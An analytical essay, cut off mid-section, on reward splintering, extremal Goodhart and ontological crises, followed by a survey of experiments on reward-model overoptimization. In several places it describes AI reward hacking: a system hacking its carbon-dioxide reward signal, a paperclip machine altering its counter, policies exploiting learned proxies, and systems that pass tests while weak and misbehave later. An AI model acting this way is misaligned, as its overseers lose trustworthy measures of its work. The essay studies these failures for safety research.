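### Which parts remain informal

Armstrong acknowledges that several terms in these definitions are loose. Someone has to decide how simple a natural refactoring must be and how large a disagreement must be to count, so he would prefer to speak of degrees of naturalness and splintering. Simplicity also depends on the choice of features. A rule with a short definition in terms of temperature may have a longer one in terms of the difference from a standard temperature.

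Whether a reward splinters can also depend on the number of steps between the training model and the new one. Suppose an agent trained on red cubes and blue eggs has a model with only one feature, colour. It moves to a factory with objects of every colour and shape, where the natural refactoring of its reward is still to count red objects. If it then learns about shape, counting red objects remains the only natural choice because its reward already worked that way. But if we go directly from the training objects to the model with both features, counting cubes is just as natural. Armstrong therefore recommends comparing each new model with the training model, since a series of small, unambiguous steps can hide the choice between counting red objects and counting cubes.

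It is also unclear which relations between models the formalism should allow. In *Generalised models as a category*, Armstrong restates his ideas in category theory, a branch of mathematics about objects and the transformations between them. There, a relation can link an environment in one model to any number of environments in the other. Armstrong is not fully convinced that category theory is useful, but he thinks fitting a structure into it makes people think carefully.

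The category theorist argues that these relations are not yet specified precisely enough to support further results. A relation only records whether two environments are compatible, while the links between features in Q can be probabilistic. If the new model contradicts the old one about part of the world, it also isn't clear what "compatible" means. The theorist suggests replacing the relation with a probability distribution over the features of both models together, from which one could recover each model's own Q, but warns that this may not work when Q is defined for only some environments.

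Armstrong similarly judges in his slides that changes to E fit well into the formalism, but that the features are not well integrated and improvements to Q are not integrated at all. The formalism therefore describes how an agent reaches new environments better than it describes how an agent acquires a new ontology.

### Painted bleggs and an assay

Extremal Goodhart takes the world outside E, even if F stays fixed, whereas an ontological crisis changes F, even if the world stays fixed. The factory can have either problem.

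In the first case, the agent paints the 50 bleggs red. This doubles the proxy U, the red count, to 100, but the goal V doesn't change, since the factory still has 50 cubes and 50 objects with palladium. The agent's model can already describe a red egg, because it has colours and shapes. But no environment in E contains red eggs, and colour no longer indicates shape.

An agent that plans this must know what paint does, so it needs a model that covers red eggs. The relevant E for the comparison is the one in the model the designer used to choose the reward.

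Painting the bleggs is also an example of causal Goodhart, like putting a basketball team in high-heeled shoes. To separate extremal from causal Goodhart, suppose the agent has no paint and can only choose which batch of objects to buy. Every batch has 50 rubes and 50 bleggs, but in one batch in a million a supplier fault has turned the eggs red. An agent that takes the reddest of ten batches has about one chance in 100,000 of buying a faulty one. If it takes the reddest of ten million, it is almost certain to buy one, which takes the factory outside E through selection alone.

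In the second case, an assay finds vanadium in 5 of the 50 rubes, though nobody has painted or moved anything. The agent adds the type of metal to its features. There are still 50 red objects and 50 cubes, but only 45 objects contain palladium. The reward could now be 50 or 45, depending on what "rube" refers to.

| Situation | Red objects | Cubes | Objects thought to contain palladium | Value of R\* |
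|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| The agent paints the bleggs | 100 | 50 | 50 | 50 + 50α |
| The assay finds vanadium in 5 rubes | 50 | 50 | 45 | 50 − 5γ |
| Both | 100 | 50 | 45 | 50 + 50α − 5γ |

At the start, the weights make no difference. Painting the bleggs makes α matter, and the assay makes γ matter. As with b in the happiness score, the original examples don't determine either weight.

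The choice of q can determine the reward without anyone noticing. If q ignores the metal, the factory with 5 vanadium cubes corresponds to the old factory with 50 rubes, and every refactoring must give it a reward of 50. If q covers only factories in which every red cube contains palladium, the actual factory is outside E\*₀ and a reward of 45 is also possible. Armstrong uses the narrower q in a similar example, where a classifier learns about metals after training, but the definition of a refinement allows both.

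He has also proposed measuring the severity of an ontological crisis by how far the probabilities in one model would have to change to match those in the other. If q does not depend on the metal, this distance is zero for the assay, because the new model predicts colours and shapes just as the old one did. So adopting a new model can raise a question about a goal without correcting any of the old model's predictions.

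Whether the right count is 50 or 45 depends on what the count is for. In *Disguised Queries*, about 98% of bleggs contain vanadium and the other 2% contain palladium. The worker should put a palladium blegg in the rube bin, since the factory wants the metal. But palladium bleggs glow in the dark as often as other bleggs do, so anyone predicting whether one will glow should still treat it as a blegg. Yudkowsky concludes that "is it a blegg?" can stand for different questions on different occasions. Likewise, a customer buying palladium would count 45 rubes, and one buying red cubes for decoration would count 50.

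If the designer wanted palladium all along, the assay shows that the red count was always 5 too high, and the agent can now use a better measure. An ontological crisis occurs only if the goal was to have rubes and nobody had decided whether the colour or the metal mattered.

### When the choice of meaning affects the agent's actions

Two meanings of a reward can give different totals and still recommend the same action. *Reward splintering for AI design* proposes a measure of how much they conflict. Each candidate reward r gets a weight

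f(r) = exp(−d(r, R) − c(r)),

where d(r, R) is how far r is from R on the labelled examples and c(r) is how complex r is. Simple candidates that fit the examples well get the most weight. Let m(r) be the highest expected value of r that the agent could achieve. The measure is then

Σ f(r)·m(r) − m(Σ f(r)·r).

The first term is what the agent could achieve if it maximized each candidate separately, and the second is the best it can do for all of them with a single plan.

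Suppose the number of red objects and the number of cubes each have a weight of ½. The agent has a spare hour in which it can either paint the 50 bleggs red or make 10 more rubes. Painting would give 100 red objects and 50 cubes, and making rubes would give 60 of each. Taken separately, the highest possible counts are 100 red objects and 60 cubes, which average 80. The best single plan is painting, which averages 75, so the measure is 80 − 75 = 5.

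If painting took no time, the agent could do both and have 110 red objects and 60 cubes. This plan is best for either candidate, so the measure is zero. The red count would be badly wrong, but somebody who only wanted cubes would have lost nothing. The harm in the recommendation system and in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model came from competition for a resource, which is the kind of conflict the measure detects.

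The assay also makes no difference to the agent's plans until it has to choose between the colour and the metal. Suppose it might be able to make either 10 cheap red cubes with vanadium or 5 with palladium. Making the vanadium cubes would give 60 red objects and 45 objects with palladium, while making the palladium cubes would give 55 and 50. With equal weights on colour and metal, both plans average 52.5. Learning which its designer prefers would raise the expected count to 55, so the measure is 2.5 and the agent has a good reason to ask.

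### A test with two questions

In his AXRP interview, Armstrong put these changes on a continuum, from a car painted a new colour to a change of ontology. People disagree about whether extremal Goodhart and ontological crises are one problem, but we can often separate their causes by asking two questions.

1. Would the failure occur if the agent acted but learned nothing new?
2. Would it occur if the agent learned but did not act?

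A goal fails here when interpretations of it that used to agree give different values for the actual state of the world, or when the goal has no value there. "Learning" means a change to F or Q, so looking at the painted eggs doesn't count as learning if the agent's model already predicted them.

| Acts without learning | Learns without acting | Diagnosis | Example in the factory |
|---|---|---|---|
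| Fails | Does not fail | Goodhart's law, and extremal Goodhart if the state is outside E | The agent paints the bleggs |
| Does not fail | Fails | Ontological crisis | The assay finds vanadium |
| Fails | Fails | Both problems, or a cause outside the agent | The agent paints the bleggs and the assay finds vanadium |
| Does not fail | Does not fail | A failure that needs both learning and action, or no failure | The agent discovers that paint exists and then uses it |

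The cancer treatment fails through action alone if the system already knows what acid does to a patient. De Blanc's agent with the temperature goal fails through learning alone, as does the devout Christian who loses her faith. Engineers can sometimes run the test directly on a computer program. They can freeze the program's model and let the program act in a simulation, or let it learn from recorded data without letting it act.

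Failure through action alone doesn't prove that the problem is extremal Goodhart. A scout who signs the tallest of ten ordinary players may be disappointed because of regressional Goodhart, even though all ten are within the range where height is a good guide. So we also have to check whether the state is outside E.

If the failure occurs in both conditions, the agent may not be responsible for it. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a police AI system with an old definition of death, under which people die when their hearts stop. The system would arrest heart transplant surgeons for causing many deaths. Until medicine advanced, a stopped heart went together with permanent unresponsiveness and decay of the brain. The surgeons would stop hearts whatever the system did or learned, so the failure occurs in both conditions. A control condition,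 in which the agent neither acts nor learns, reveals the outside cause. By Garrabrant's criterion, this failure isn't an instance of Goodhart's law, because nobody caused it by trying to raise a proxy.

Franklin and colleagues use "model splintering" for this kind of change in the environment, while Armstrong's formal definition concerns a move from one model to another. The term can therefore refer to a change in the world or in somebody's model of it. The two questions are useful partly because they don't depend on the term.

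Some failures require both learning and action. In an example from the AXRP interview, a system gets a reward for pictures of smiling people captioned "happy", while pictures of people who aren't smiling are captioned "sad". The system then learns to change the captions and produces pictures of unsmiling people captioned "happy". These pictures would not exist if the system had never learned to change captions, or had learned but never done it.

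Armstrong says that we can describe this system as having gained either a capability or knowledge about the world. The test gives a more definite answer once we specify what the system knew at the start. If it already knew how to write captions and only lacked access to them, action alone is enough to cause the failure. This answer also depends on counting failures only in the actual world. Under Armstrong's definition, splintering requires only that two meanings disagree in some environment that is possible under the new model, so the reward splinters as soon as the system learns that captions and faces can differ.

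### How the failures differ in practice

The table below compares the failures in other respects. An asterisk marks an inference from the definitions and examples rather than a claim from the literature.

| | Extremal Goodhart | Ontological crisis |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | The world leaves E, and F can stay fixed\* | F changes, and the world can stay fixed\* |
| Trigger | Selection or action that makes U very high | A model that predicts better or is more efficient |
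| Does more optimization make it worse? | Often, beyond the range where U tracks V | Not directly\* |
| Can an agent with a fixed ontology suffer it? | Yes\* | No, but the people who use it can\* |
| Signs beforehand | Plans that lead to unusual combinations of features\*, though there may be little warning | Wrong predictions by the old model\*, though there may be none\* |

The entries on triggers follow Manheim and Garrabrant for extremal Goodhart, and de Blanc and Arbital for ontological crises. The point that there may be little warning comes from Demski and Garrabrant. The other unmarked entry, on optimization, follows from mathematical examples of extremal Goodhart, such as Garrabrant's circle.

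When the agent paints bleggs, more optimization widens the gap between U and V. Painting one blegg makes the red count 1 too high, and painting all of them makes it 50 too high. The gap stops growing when the agent runs out of bleggs, much as the loss in Neth's example stopped when beauty reached its minimum. After the assay, by contrast, the two counts differ by 5 whether the agent is strong or weak. A strong agent that settled on the wrong meaning could still do more damage than a weak one, because it could fill the factory with vanadium cubes.

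A machine with only a colour sensor can suffer extremal Goodhart. It would count painted eggs as rubes and could be built to seek them out. But it could never have an ontological crisis, because its model cannot represent the result of an assay. Its owner would read the result and have to decide what the machine should count. The programmer of a diamond maximizer that considers only worlds made of classical atoms is in a similar position.

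Whether an ontology is fixed depends partly on how we describe the agent. One reader of Armstrong's proposal pointed out that in many machine-learning systems F never changes and all learning changes Q. We could describe any system this way by including in F, from the start, every feature it might use. An ontological crisis would then be impossible by definition, but the designer's problem would remain. A more informative question is whether the goal's terms still refer to something in the model the agent uses to plan.

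The possible warning signs also differ. An agent that plans to paint the bleggs can predict the result before it acts and notice that no environment in E contains red eggs. This works only if its model includes the relevant features. The machine with the colour sensor cannot distinguish a red egg from other red objects, though it could notice that 100 red objects is an unusual number.

Before an ontological crisis, the old model may start to make wrong predictions, as classical physics did about atoms. But there was no such warning before the assay, since the old model had been right about every colour and shape. Another reader of Armstrong's proposal suggested that people can tell a revised model from a splintered goal by how they feel, surprised in the first case and torn in the second. The assay would surprise everyone at the factory. Someone who only wanted palladium would know at once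 that there were 45 rubes, while someone who had always thought of rubes as both red cubes and sources of palladium might be torn.

An artificial agent may have nothing that corresponds to either feeling. Armstrong observes that AIXI, which predicts its sensor readings with every possible program, would move from classical to quantum physics without difficulty. It would shift probability toward programs that produce quantum results. It makes such shifts after every observation, so nothing in its algorithm would distinguish a revolution in physics from an ordinary update.

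## How one failure brings on the other, and whether they are one problem

In an agent that both acts and learns, either failure can lead to the other. Optimization may take the agent into states its model predicts badly, which gives it a reason to change the model. With a better model, it may then find ways to reach states its designers never considered.

### Extreme states that call for a new model

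One mole of nitrogen at 300 K and atmospheric pressure fills about 24.6 litres. At that density the ideal gas law, P = RT/V for one mole, can ignore the size of the molecules and the forces between them. Van der Waals' equation corrects for both:

P = RT/(V − b) − a/V².

In the HyperPhysics page *van der Waals Equation of State*, a corrects for the forces between molecules and b corrects for their size. Mombourquette's *Table of selected van der Waals Parameters* (2020) gives nitrogen's values as a = 0.137 Pa·m⁶/mol² and b = 0.0000387 m³/mol, or 0.0387 litres per mole. Suppose we compress the mole to 0.05 litres.

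1. R is 8.314 J/(mol·K), so RT is about 2,494 joules per mole.
2. The ideal gas law gives 2,494 ÷ 0.00005 ≈ 49.9 million pascals, or 492 atmospheres.
3. In van der Waals' equation, subtracting b from the volume leaves 0.0000113 m³, and 2,494 ÷ 0.0000113 ≈ 220.7 million pascals.
4. The attraction between molecules takes off 0.137 ÷ 0.00005² = 54.8 million pascals. That leaves about 165.9 million, or 1,640 atmospheres.

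| Volume | b as a share of the volume | Ideal gas law | Van der Waals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24.6 litres | 0.16% | 1.00 atm | 1.00 atm |
| 1 litre | 3.9% | 24.6 atm | 24.3 atm |
| 0.1 litres | 39% | 246 atm | 266 atm |
| 0.05 litres | 77% | 492 atm | 1,640 atm |

At one litre the correction is small and negative, because attraction between molecules matters more than their size. Extending that trend to 0.05 litres would suggest a pressure below the ideal gas law's 492 atmospheres. The van der Waals result at that volume is also very sensitive to b. HyperPhysics lists a b about 2% higher, which raises the pressure to about 1,780 atmospheres. The real pressure of nitrogen at this density is somewhere near 1,000 atmospheres, so van der Waals' equation is about as far off as the ideal gas law, but too high instead of too low. An engineer who needed an accurate figure would have to change models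 again.

Suppose a controller has to pack as much nitrogen as possible into a vessel that withstands 600 atmospheres, and plans with the ideal gas law. A mole in every 0.05 litres looks safe under that law, but it would burst the vessel. This failure can happen without an ontological crisis, because the controller could keep its old model throughout.

If the controller compresses the gas gradually and watches the gauge, it has a reason to adopt a model that includes b. In the new model, "the volume of the gas" can mean the volume of the container, 0.05 litres, or the space left after subtracting b, 0.0113 litres. At atmospheric pressure the two differ by only 0.16%, so nobody had a reason to choose between them. After compression, the container volume satisfies a safety rule that requires at least 0.03 litres of room per mole, but the remaining space violates it.

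### Better models that open up new actions

In his AXRP interview, Armstrong describes becoming more capable as changing, and presumably improving, an agent's model of the world. If the model improves but the goal's definition stays the same, he expects the result to go badly wrong.

The diamond maximizer, which makes as much diamond as it can, is an example. If it knows only chemistry, it can rearrange existing carbon, which is about half a percent of the ordinary matter in our galaxy by mass. If it learns nuclear physics, it can consider fusing helium, which is about a quarter of that matter, into carbon, as some stars do. It could then plan a ball of carbon a few times as wide as the Earth. Physicists expect that at the centre of such a ball, under more than ten million atmospheres, diamond would change into a different crystal in which each atom still has four neighbours. The definition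 that counts carbon atoms bonded to four others would include this crystal, but someone who thought of diamond as the stone in a ring might not call it diamond.

Learning about the world does not always change what an agent does. Pärnpuu imagines an agent that does everyday jobs, such as driving people to work, and chooses among them by their effect on economic growth. It then learns astrophysics and discovers that the Earth is a tiny part of the universe. He worries that the agent would then assign its jobs almost no value and turn to something undesirable. But dividing every value by the same enormous number does not change their order, so the agent should keep driving people to work. The discovery becomes dangerous if the agent also learns of a more valuable option, such as taking the cars apart to build spacecraft.

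New options also limit what designers can learn from testing. *Context disaster*, an essay on whether an AI system's good behaviour carries over to new conditions, considers an optimistic argument. In this argument, a careful engineer watches each system while it is weak and rejects any that misbehaves, so only benevolent systems become strong.

The factory that sorts red cubes from blue eggs shows how this can fail. Suppose the engineer has 100 systems: 50 maximize the number of red objects and 50 the number of cubes. Before they know about paint, they all behave alike, so she has no reason to reject any. Half of the systems she approves will start painting eggs once they learn how. Observing them for longer under the same conditions wouldn't help, but giving them paint in a test would.

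### When people's own concepts divide

An agent may also fully understand a new state while the people it works for have no settled view of it. In *Beyond the human training distribution*, Armstrong imagines an AI system that runs a company, having learned from examples of executives' decisions and their effects on the share price. The system has the company make semi-sentient teddy bears, grown partly from cloned human brain tissue, and hands out prototypes at the annual shareholder meeting. As the system planned, the public is appalled, the government bans further production and the company closes, but the shareholders now own the only such bears in existence, which bring them prestige, listen sympathetically and manage their social media accounts.

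Armstrong finds two gaps in the goal. The first is that the share price no longer measures what the shareholders have gained, but somebody could estimate the value of the bears and compare it with the lost shares. The second is whether making the bears was acceptable, which is harder to decide. People might compare the bears to pets, servants or stolen tissue, and Armstrong thinks their verdict may depend on which comparison they happen to think of first.

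He is fairly optimistic about such verdicts, because people rarely extend their values in disastrous ways. Hardly anyone concludes, for instance, that hacking the stock ticker is the moral way to raise a share price. But the evidence for this comes mostly from situations that nobody selected. An optimizer can choose which unfamiliar situation people face, and perhaps how they first hear about it.

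Armstrong's historical example of a divided concept is honour. It has meant reputation, chastity, vengeance, a code of conduct and personal integrity, but he suspects that most people in cultures with a strong sense of honour felt it was a single, definite thing. He asks how badly things would have gone if Homer had programmed an ancient Greek AI to increase people's honour. Honour divided without any powerful optimizer, so the example shows that a moral concept can divide, but not that optimization would cause it to.

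Heat is a better example of the effect of an extreme state. Armstrong points out in the AXRP interview that the everyday idea of a hot day has at least two descendants, the physicist's temperature and the sensation of warmth. On the ground they usually agree. Several hundred kilometres up, the air can exceed 1,000 °C but is too thin to warm anybody. An agent told to keep people somewhere hot would have to know which of the two the instruction referred to.

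A concept can also change without leaving people unsure how to apply it. Armstrong's favourite example is the path from the declaration that all men are created equal to votes for women. This contradicts what the declaration's signatories intended, but he thinks it follows fairly directly from what they declared. The people who make that judgement already accept the conclusion, and many people in the eighteenth century would have drawn a different one.

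### The case for a single problem

According to Pärnpuu, Armstrong suggested in 2016 that an ontological crisis and bad behaviour outside the training environment might be the same problem. In both, an agent has come to rely on regular features of its surroundings and can no longer do so, either because it has discovered that they were never what it thought or because the surroundings have changed. Armstrong later wrote that most problems in AI safety seem to be variants of splintering.

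One argument for this view is that an agent often can't tell the causes apart. When the gauge on the nitrogen vessel reads 1,000 atmospheres instead of 492, the gas law may be wrong, or the vessel may contain more gas than the controller believes. The controller has to decide whether to keep compressing before it knows which explanation is right.

Another argument is that the same event often fits several descriptions. Armstrong and his colleague Rebecca Gorman consider an AI system tasked with lowering carbon dioxide in the air, as measured by detectors around the world. If the system hacks its own reward signal, we could say that the concept of measured carbon dioxide has broken down, that the carbon dioxide no longer correlates with the reward, or that the reward no longer correlates with its signal. Armstrong thinks all three descriptions fit because the label stands for a bundle of features,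 as "happiness" does.

The ease of redescribing both failures as splintering also counts against treating them as one problem, since a category that fits everything explains little. Armstrong himself noticed that he could connect almost every recent post on AI safety to splintering, and he warned that this was not necessarily a good sign. In another essay he defines an AI system's environment so broadly that it includes the system's own capabilities and model of the world. That makes every change of model a change of environment, so the two failures become one by definition.

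### Black cats and white dogs

Koen Holtman, author of *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021), objected to treating the two failures as one problem in a comment on Armstrong's proposal. His example is a program that classifies pictures of 100 by 100 pixels, in 24-bit colour, as cats or dogs. The engineers train it only on black cats and white dogs, so it learns to go by colour. Then they show it white cats, black dogs and cats that look a bit like pandas.

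The program now makes mistakes, although its model is the same as before. The training set covered a minute fraction of the 2^240,000 possible pictures, but the program's features, F, include a symbol for every one of them, so even the strangest cat was in F from the start. Its probabilities, Q, haven't changed either. Holtman therefore proposed that going outside the training distribution happens to a system, whereas a learning system causes its own splintering. He also offered a milder version, in which splintering is one condition with two possible causes.

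The classifier shows that a goal can fail without any change of model, but it is an example of distribution shift, not extremal Goodhart, because nobody is optimizing anything. If someone searched all possible pictures for the one with the highest cat score, the winner might be a very dark picture with no animal in it. F would contain that picture too, and selecting it would be a clear case of extremal Goodhart.

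Extremal Goodhart and ontological crises are better distinguished by what changes, the world or the model, than by whether the system causes the change. Extremal Goodhart involves a change in the world, which the system can cause itself. An agent that paints eggs red, for example, has left its training distribution by its own action. An ontological crisis involves a change in the model, which can come from outside, as when engineers retrain the system on new data.

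Armstrong could still say that the classifier's goal has splintered, since "black" and "cat" applied to the same things in training and no longer do. But saying so requires a model that represents both colour and species, which the engineers have and the classifier may not.

### Redescribing features as probabilities

We can write down the same model in more than one way, which complicates even a distinction between changes in the world and changes in the model. Holtman, a reader, pointed out that F can be fixed from the start, which makes an ontological crisis impossible by definition.

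In the factory example, an assay finds that 5 of the 50 red cubes contain vanadium instead of palladium. We could include metal in the agent's features from the beginning, rather than adding it after the assay. Under Q, a red cube would at first be almost certain to contain palladium. After the assay, that probability would fall to 0.9, and F would not change.

How low the original probability of vanadium was turns out to matter. By Bayes' rule,

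P(vanadium | assay) = P(assay | vanadium) · P(vanadium) / P(assay).

If P(vanadium) starts at exactly zero, the right-hand side is zero whatever the assay finds, so an agent that follows the rule could never learn that a cube contains vanadium. An agent that does learn this must have started with a positive probability, such as one in a thousand. To calculate expected rewards, it also needed a reward for a red cube with vanadium.

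So under the redescription, the designer makes her decision earlier. If she chose that reward deliberately, there is no crisis when the assay arrives, because she has already said what a rube is. If it was a software default, the agent continues without a crisis, but with a meaning that nobody chose. If the probability did start at zero, the agent needs something other than Bayes' rule to take in the result, and its reward may be undefined for the new case. Armstrong makes a similar point about discoveries in general. In retrospect, we can always fit one into a Bayesian framework with enough possibilities, but the difficulty was that the feature was missing at the time.

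The redescription therefore shows that "a change to F" is a poor definition of an ontological crisis, but it does not make the crisis the same as extremal Goodhart. Painting the eggs changes how many red eggs there are, while the assay changes what the agent believes about cubes that were already there. This difference remains however we divide the agent's model into F and Q.

### Whether the difference affects what to do

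Armstrong asked Holtman why the distinction was important, since insights about one situation may apply to the other. Holtman answered that it matters for prevention. Engineers can stop a classifier from failing on strange pictures by improving its surroundings or having it detect when the pictures stop resembling the training set. But to prevent learning from disconnecting a goal from the model, they have to add something to the learning system itself. Holtman agreed that once a system is failing, the options, such as switching it off, are much the same in both cases.

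Holtman's paper contains such a safeguard for the learning system. The reward refers only to physical sensor readings, and every model the system learns must predict those readings correctly for each possible action. The rest of the model can be almost impossible to interpret. A machine that makes paperclips might replace the atoms in its model with quantum fields, but the model would still have to contain the number that the paperclip counter will show.

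The safeguard does not keep that number tied to paperclips. Holtman points out that the machine could raise the count by making more paperclips, altering the counter, or altering the computer that receives the count. If the machine estimated that altering the equipment had a 1% chance of setting the count to 10^10,000, that option would score far higher than making paperclips. A design that protects the goal from changes in the machine's model can therefore still let the machine push its proxy to an extreme.

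This supports Holtman on prevention, because a safeguard against one failure may not protect against the other. Armstrong could reply that the counter and the paperclips are two features that used to match, so an agent that watched for splintering would notice both the tampering and the quantum fields. That is a good reason to look for one method of detecting both failures.

Holtman may even have conceded too much about what to do afterwards. Workers can strip the paint from the eggs and return the factory to conditions in which counting red objects was reliable. Nothing similar would work after the assay, because the vanadium would still be in the cubes even if the agent went back to its old model. Switching the agent off would prevent further harm in either case, but after the assay the owner would still have to decide what counts as a rube.

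Different additions to a model can also call for opposite responses. Pärnpuu compares the agent that drives people to work and learns astrophysics with a language program that at first reads only letters and then discovers punctuation. The agent should ignore the rest of the universe, but the program should use punctuation, because it distinguishes "You know what this is" from "You know what, this is…". He bases the choice on the designer's original intent, which neither system can infer from its new model.

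Armstrong told Holtman that he was most interested in what an agent could do for itself when it suspected trouble, ideally while it kept running. After hearing him answer questions at a talk, Holtman concluded that Armstrong was mainly concerned with how people's ideas of their own values change. If people start to disagree about what an old moral word means, the agent has to find out and then decide how to stay aligned with them. Holtman thought that existing measures of uncertainty would help but shouldn't be expected to catch every bad situation. Armstrong replied that detection was a matter of degree and only part of a process he hoped to automate. In the case of honour, a good measure of uncertainty might have revealed that reputation and integrity no longer went together, but somebody would still have had to decide which of them Homer's AI should increase.

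## What experiments on learned proxies show

Researchers can study how a proxy fails by training a model to predict what people want and then optimizing for what it predicts. Most such experiments use a reward model, a neural network that scores answers to requests. Developers usually train it on people's choices between pairs of answers, then adjust a language model, called the policy, to write answers that score well. The score is the proxy U, and what people want from the answers is V. Measuring V throughout a long optimization would take an enormous number of human judgements, so most researchers use a second model in place of people.

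### A gold model in place of people

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" model, whose scores stood in for V. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, kept a tenth of the pairs for testing, and trained proxies on the rest. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, and the policy usually had 1.2 billion.

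They optimized each proxy in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the policy generates n answers and the one with the highest proxy score is kept. Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself, step by step, to make high-scoring answers more likely. For both methods, they measured distance from the original policy as d = √KL, where KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the new policy and the original. For best-of-n, KL is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so 1,000 answers give a d of about 2.4 and 60,000 give about 3.2.

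The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Two formulas fitted the gold score well:

best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β ln d)

The score is 0 at the start, and α and β are fitted numbers that differ between the two methods. If α = 1 and β = 0.2 for best-of-n, the gold score peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5, which takes about 1,400 answers, and returns to 0 when d is 5, which would take about 200 billion. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so their gold scores peaked later and higher.

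They blamed the fall mainly on extremal Goodhart. Regressional Goodhart with independent, normally distributed noise could make the gains smaller than the proxy predicted, but couldn't reverse them. Optimization also moves the answers away from those the proxy was trained on. If longer answers were always better in the training data, for example, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping.

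This argument is partly by elimination and depends on the noise being normal. Independent errors with heavy tails can also make the expected V rise and then fall, but they can't push it below the average for unselected answers, because a higher V always improves an answer's chance of selection. A gold score that ended up below its starting point would therefore be better evidence for extremal Goodhart than one that only fell from its peak.

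### How often the curve turns down

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, calls the rise and fall remarkably consistent across training methods and model sizes. But an imperfect proxy doesn't always produce this pattern. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that scores every answer too high by the same amount. Such a proxy still ranks every answer correctly, so best-of-n can do no harm however large n is. With other errors, V may fall from the start, or fall and then recover.

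*Better Call Reward* (2026) reports a fall in accuracy that seems to have begun early in the training of a model on legal questions. It measures accuracy against correct answers, without a gold model. At three checkpoints in the first tenth of training, accuracy was 50%, 44% and 33%, while the proxy score rose. By the end, on 320 questions kept out of training, the model got 141 wrong that it had previously got right, and only 4 right that it had previously got wrong. Its answers had become longer, with more citations and legal jargon. The failure is serious, but it is not a clear case of extremal Goodhart, because the proxy had almost no correlation with correctness at any stage of training.

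In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) estimated how often V rises and then falls in decision problems small enough to solve by computer. These included grids of up to 14 by 14 squares, branching trees, and random problems with up to 512 states. For each problem, they drew two reward functions at random, treated one as V, and created a series of progressively worse proxies by mixing in more of the other. V rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. That figure depends on how they generated the problems and proxies, so it doesn't predict how often the effect occurs in language models. The experiments do show that it can occur without a neural network or human feedback.

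Their explanation is geometric. We can describe an agent by how often it takes each action in each state. The possible combinations of frequencies form a solid with flat faces, and each reward function increases in one fixed direction through it. If the directions of U and V are less than 90° apart, an agent inside the solid raises V as it raises U. When it reaches a face, it has to turn and continue along that face, and the new direction may lower V. The same can happen at the next face. The smaller the angle between U and V, the less likely a turn is to lower V.

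For example, suppose a robot has three hours a day to visit two rooms. V is the number of visits to room B, and U is the total number of visits. A visit to A takes one hour and a visit to B takes two. The robot starts with an average of half a visit to each and adds to both equally, since that is the steepest way to raise U. At one visit to each, it runs out of time. From then on it can raise U only by giving up visits to B, each of which frees enough time for two visits to A. It ends with three visits to A and none to B, so V rises from 0.5 to 1 and then falls to 0. If A took two hours and B took one, the robot would end with three visits to B under the same U.

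The time limit has the same effect as the boundary in Garrabrant's circle. To predict that effect, the robot has to know both the correlation between U and V and which visits are slow.

### Accuracy on fixed data

A proxy's agreement with the gold model on a fixed test set is a weaker guide than people once hoped to how well the proxy will withstand optimization. Gao and colleagues had suspected that two proxies with the same test error would be equally robust, and found weak evidence for this. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, found a clear mismatch between test agreement and robustness in creative writing. Their 32-billion-parameter gold model learned from votes on stories posted to Reddit. The proxies are smaller language models that compare two stories. Some give a verdict immediately, and others write out their reasoning first.

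On human-written stories, the reasoning proxies at every size agreed with the gold model more often than the proxies that gave immediate verdicts. But when Raychev and colleagues used the proxies to train policies, the immediate-verdict proxies led to higher peak gold ratings in seven of eight matched comparisons. One reasoning proxy trained a better policy when its accuracy was 79.2% than it did after more training had raised its accuracy to 82.3%. The two kinds of proxy learned by different methods, so the experiment doesn't establish that reasoning caused the difference.

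Average accuracy can mislead because optimization depends on some parts of the proxy's ranking much more than others. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows this for reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the original policy. Let u be an answer's rank under the proxy, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. Training multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor proportional to e^(u/t), where a smaller t means a weaker penalty. With t = 0.1, the top tenth of answers receives 63% of the probability and the bottom tenth less than 0.01%. With t = 0.05, the top tenth receives 86%. A proxy could rank the whole bottom half at random and barely affect the quality of the trained policy's answers, but mistakes near the top would lower it a great deal.

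The test set may contain few answers as good as the highest-scoring ones, which also change during training. *CARE* (2026) points out that the policy's answers change unpredictably, so a scoring rule fixed before training can become inaccurate among the answers that now score highest.

Gao and colleagues found that proxies improved with more training comparisons, but they couldn't find a clean formula for the improvement. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias have since proposed one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), using a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained each proxy on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest gold score that optimizing it could reach. This peak grew slowly, roughly in line with √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons. If it were exactly proportional, going from 600 to 300,000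 comparisons would raise the peak by only 40%.

The data clearly rule out growth in proportion to M, but they distinguish less well between √(ln M) and ln M. For the smallest proxy trained on labels without noise, the √(ln M) fit explains 99.2% of the variation and the ln M fit explains 99.0%.

Aouad and colleagues also derive the formula from a simplified model in which the values of different answers are independent and normal with standard deviation σ. No policy can then improve on the original by more than

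σ√(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

where K is the divergence allowed and p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given request. Once K passes the logarithm, the bound stops rising, because the comparisons contain too little information to justify more optimization. In the experiments the gold scores were visibly not normal, and the formula fitted anyway.

### When the gold score is wrong

Gao and colleagues did not expect to see adversarial Goodhart, because they thought their models were too weak to manipulate a proxy. They warned that stronger models might do so and break the pattern. Liu, Yu and colleagues found something close to this in a policy with only 8 billion parameters (*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, 2026).

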